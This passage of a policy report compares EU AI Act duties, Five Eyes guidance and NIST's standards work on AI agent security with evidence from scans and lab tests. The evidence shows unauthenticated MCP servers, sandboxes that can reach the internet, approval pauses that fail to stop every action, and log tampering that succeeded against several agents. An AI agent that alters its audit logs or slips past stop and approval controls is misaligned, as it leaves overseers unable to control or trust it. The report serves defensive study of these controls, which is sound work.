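The logging question is based on agents writing their own logs, but the Five Eyes agencies advise against giving agents write access to logs. The shop can reconcile the two by having the agent send a statement of its intent to the gateway, which records it.

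The concept paper lists six standards that NIST might use in a demonstration project. All six, including MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE, deal with identities, permissions or connections to tools. None is a standard for protecting logs, even though NIST also asked about tamper-proof records. The project would first cover agents inside companies and leave out agents from untrusted outside sources, so a dispute between the shop's agent and another company's agent would be beyond its initial scope.

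The consultation closed on 2 April 2026. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session on 10 November, reports that NIST had received more than 600 formal responses, which had shaped the project. It still calls the project "planned". NIST intends to produce a practical guide with a working example, but organisations that need to protect agents' logs now will have to choose their own methods.

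NIST has also proposed control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system. An August 2025 concept paper proposed one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents. The catalogue already contains controls for protecting audit records and for non-repudiation, so an overlay could apply these existing requirements to agents.

### What scans and tests show about practice

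The best evidence about deployed systems comes from the academic scan of MCP servers in May 2026, in which 40.55% of 7,973 live servers (about 3,230) exposed their tools without authentication. These servers cannot follow the Five Eyes advice to refuse unregistered keys because they don't require a key, although this may not matter for those whose information is public.

The same study found at least one flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers it tested. If those servers were a random sample, we could be 95% confident that no more than about 2.5% of such servers were free of the flaws. The sample may not have been random, and the flaws may not all be serious, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a server is safe because it has a login page.

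One study found fixed keys or tokens in 53% of open-source MCP servers, but studies of published code don't show what companies run. The finding also doesn't show that agents share identities, because an operator could give each agent a separate fixed key.

The 45.6% figure for organisations that run agents on shared keys bears more directly on the guidance, because those organisations do not give each agent its own identity. But it is weaker evidence than the scan, because Otsuka and colleagues cite it from another source and an organisation may not know about every key its developers have shared.

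The evidence on stopping agents comes from laboratory tests of software, such as Khan's. These tests do not show how many companies have tested their own stop commands or could stop an agent in time.

The table compares the requirements with these findings and with others from earlier tests. The legal duties it lists apply only to high-risk systems, and only from the dates above.

| Area | EU AI Act | Five Eyes guidance | Evidence from practice |
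|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | No specific rule for agents | A separate key for each agent, mutual TLS for all calls, refusal of unregistered keys | 40.55% of 7,973 live MCP servers exposed tools without authentication |
| Isolation | Security appropriate to the risks, with no specific network rule | Separate areas for high-risk agents, with limits on the spread of a failure | All six sandboxes that Yan and colleagues checked could reach the internet despite labels that said otherwise |
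| Stopping | A way for people to interrupt the system, and suspension if it may present a risk | Live monitoring and interruption | All five frameworks with an approval pause let another action from the same step go ahead |
| Logging | Automatic records, kept for at least six months | No write access for agents, and human review of deletions | Log tampering succeeded against three of the four agents that Pirch and colleagues attacked |

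These findings do not prove a breach of the AI Act, because the duties do not apply yet and few of the tested systems are likely to be high-risk. Practice falls short of the guidance in every row, but the evidence is uneven. Only the identity row is based on thousands of live systems. The isolation row is based on a single service, whose operators have since fixed the fault. The other two rows are based on tests of a few products, mostly with default settings that a careful operator could change.
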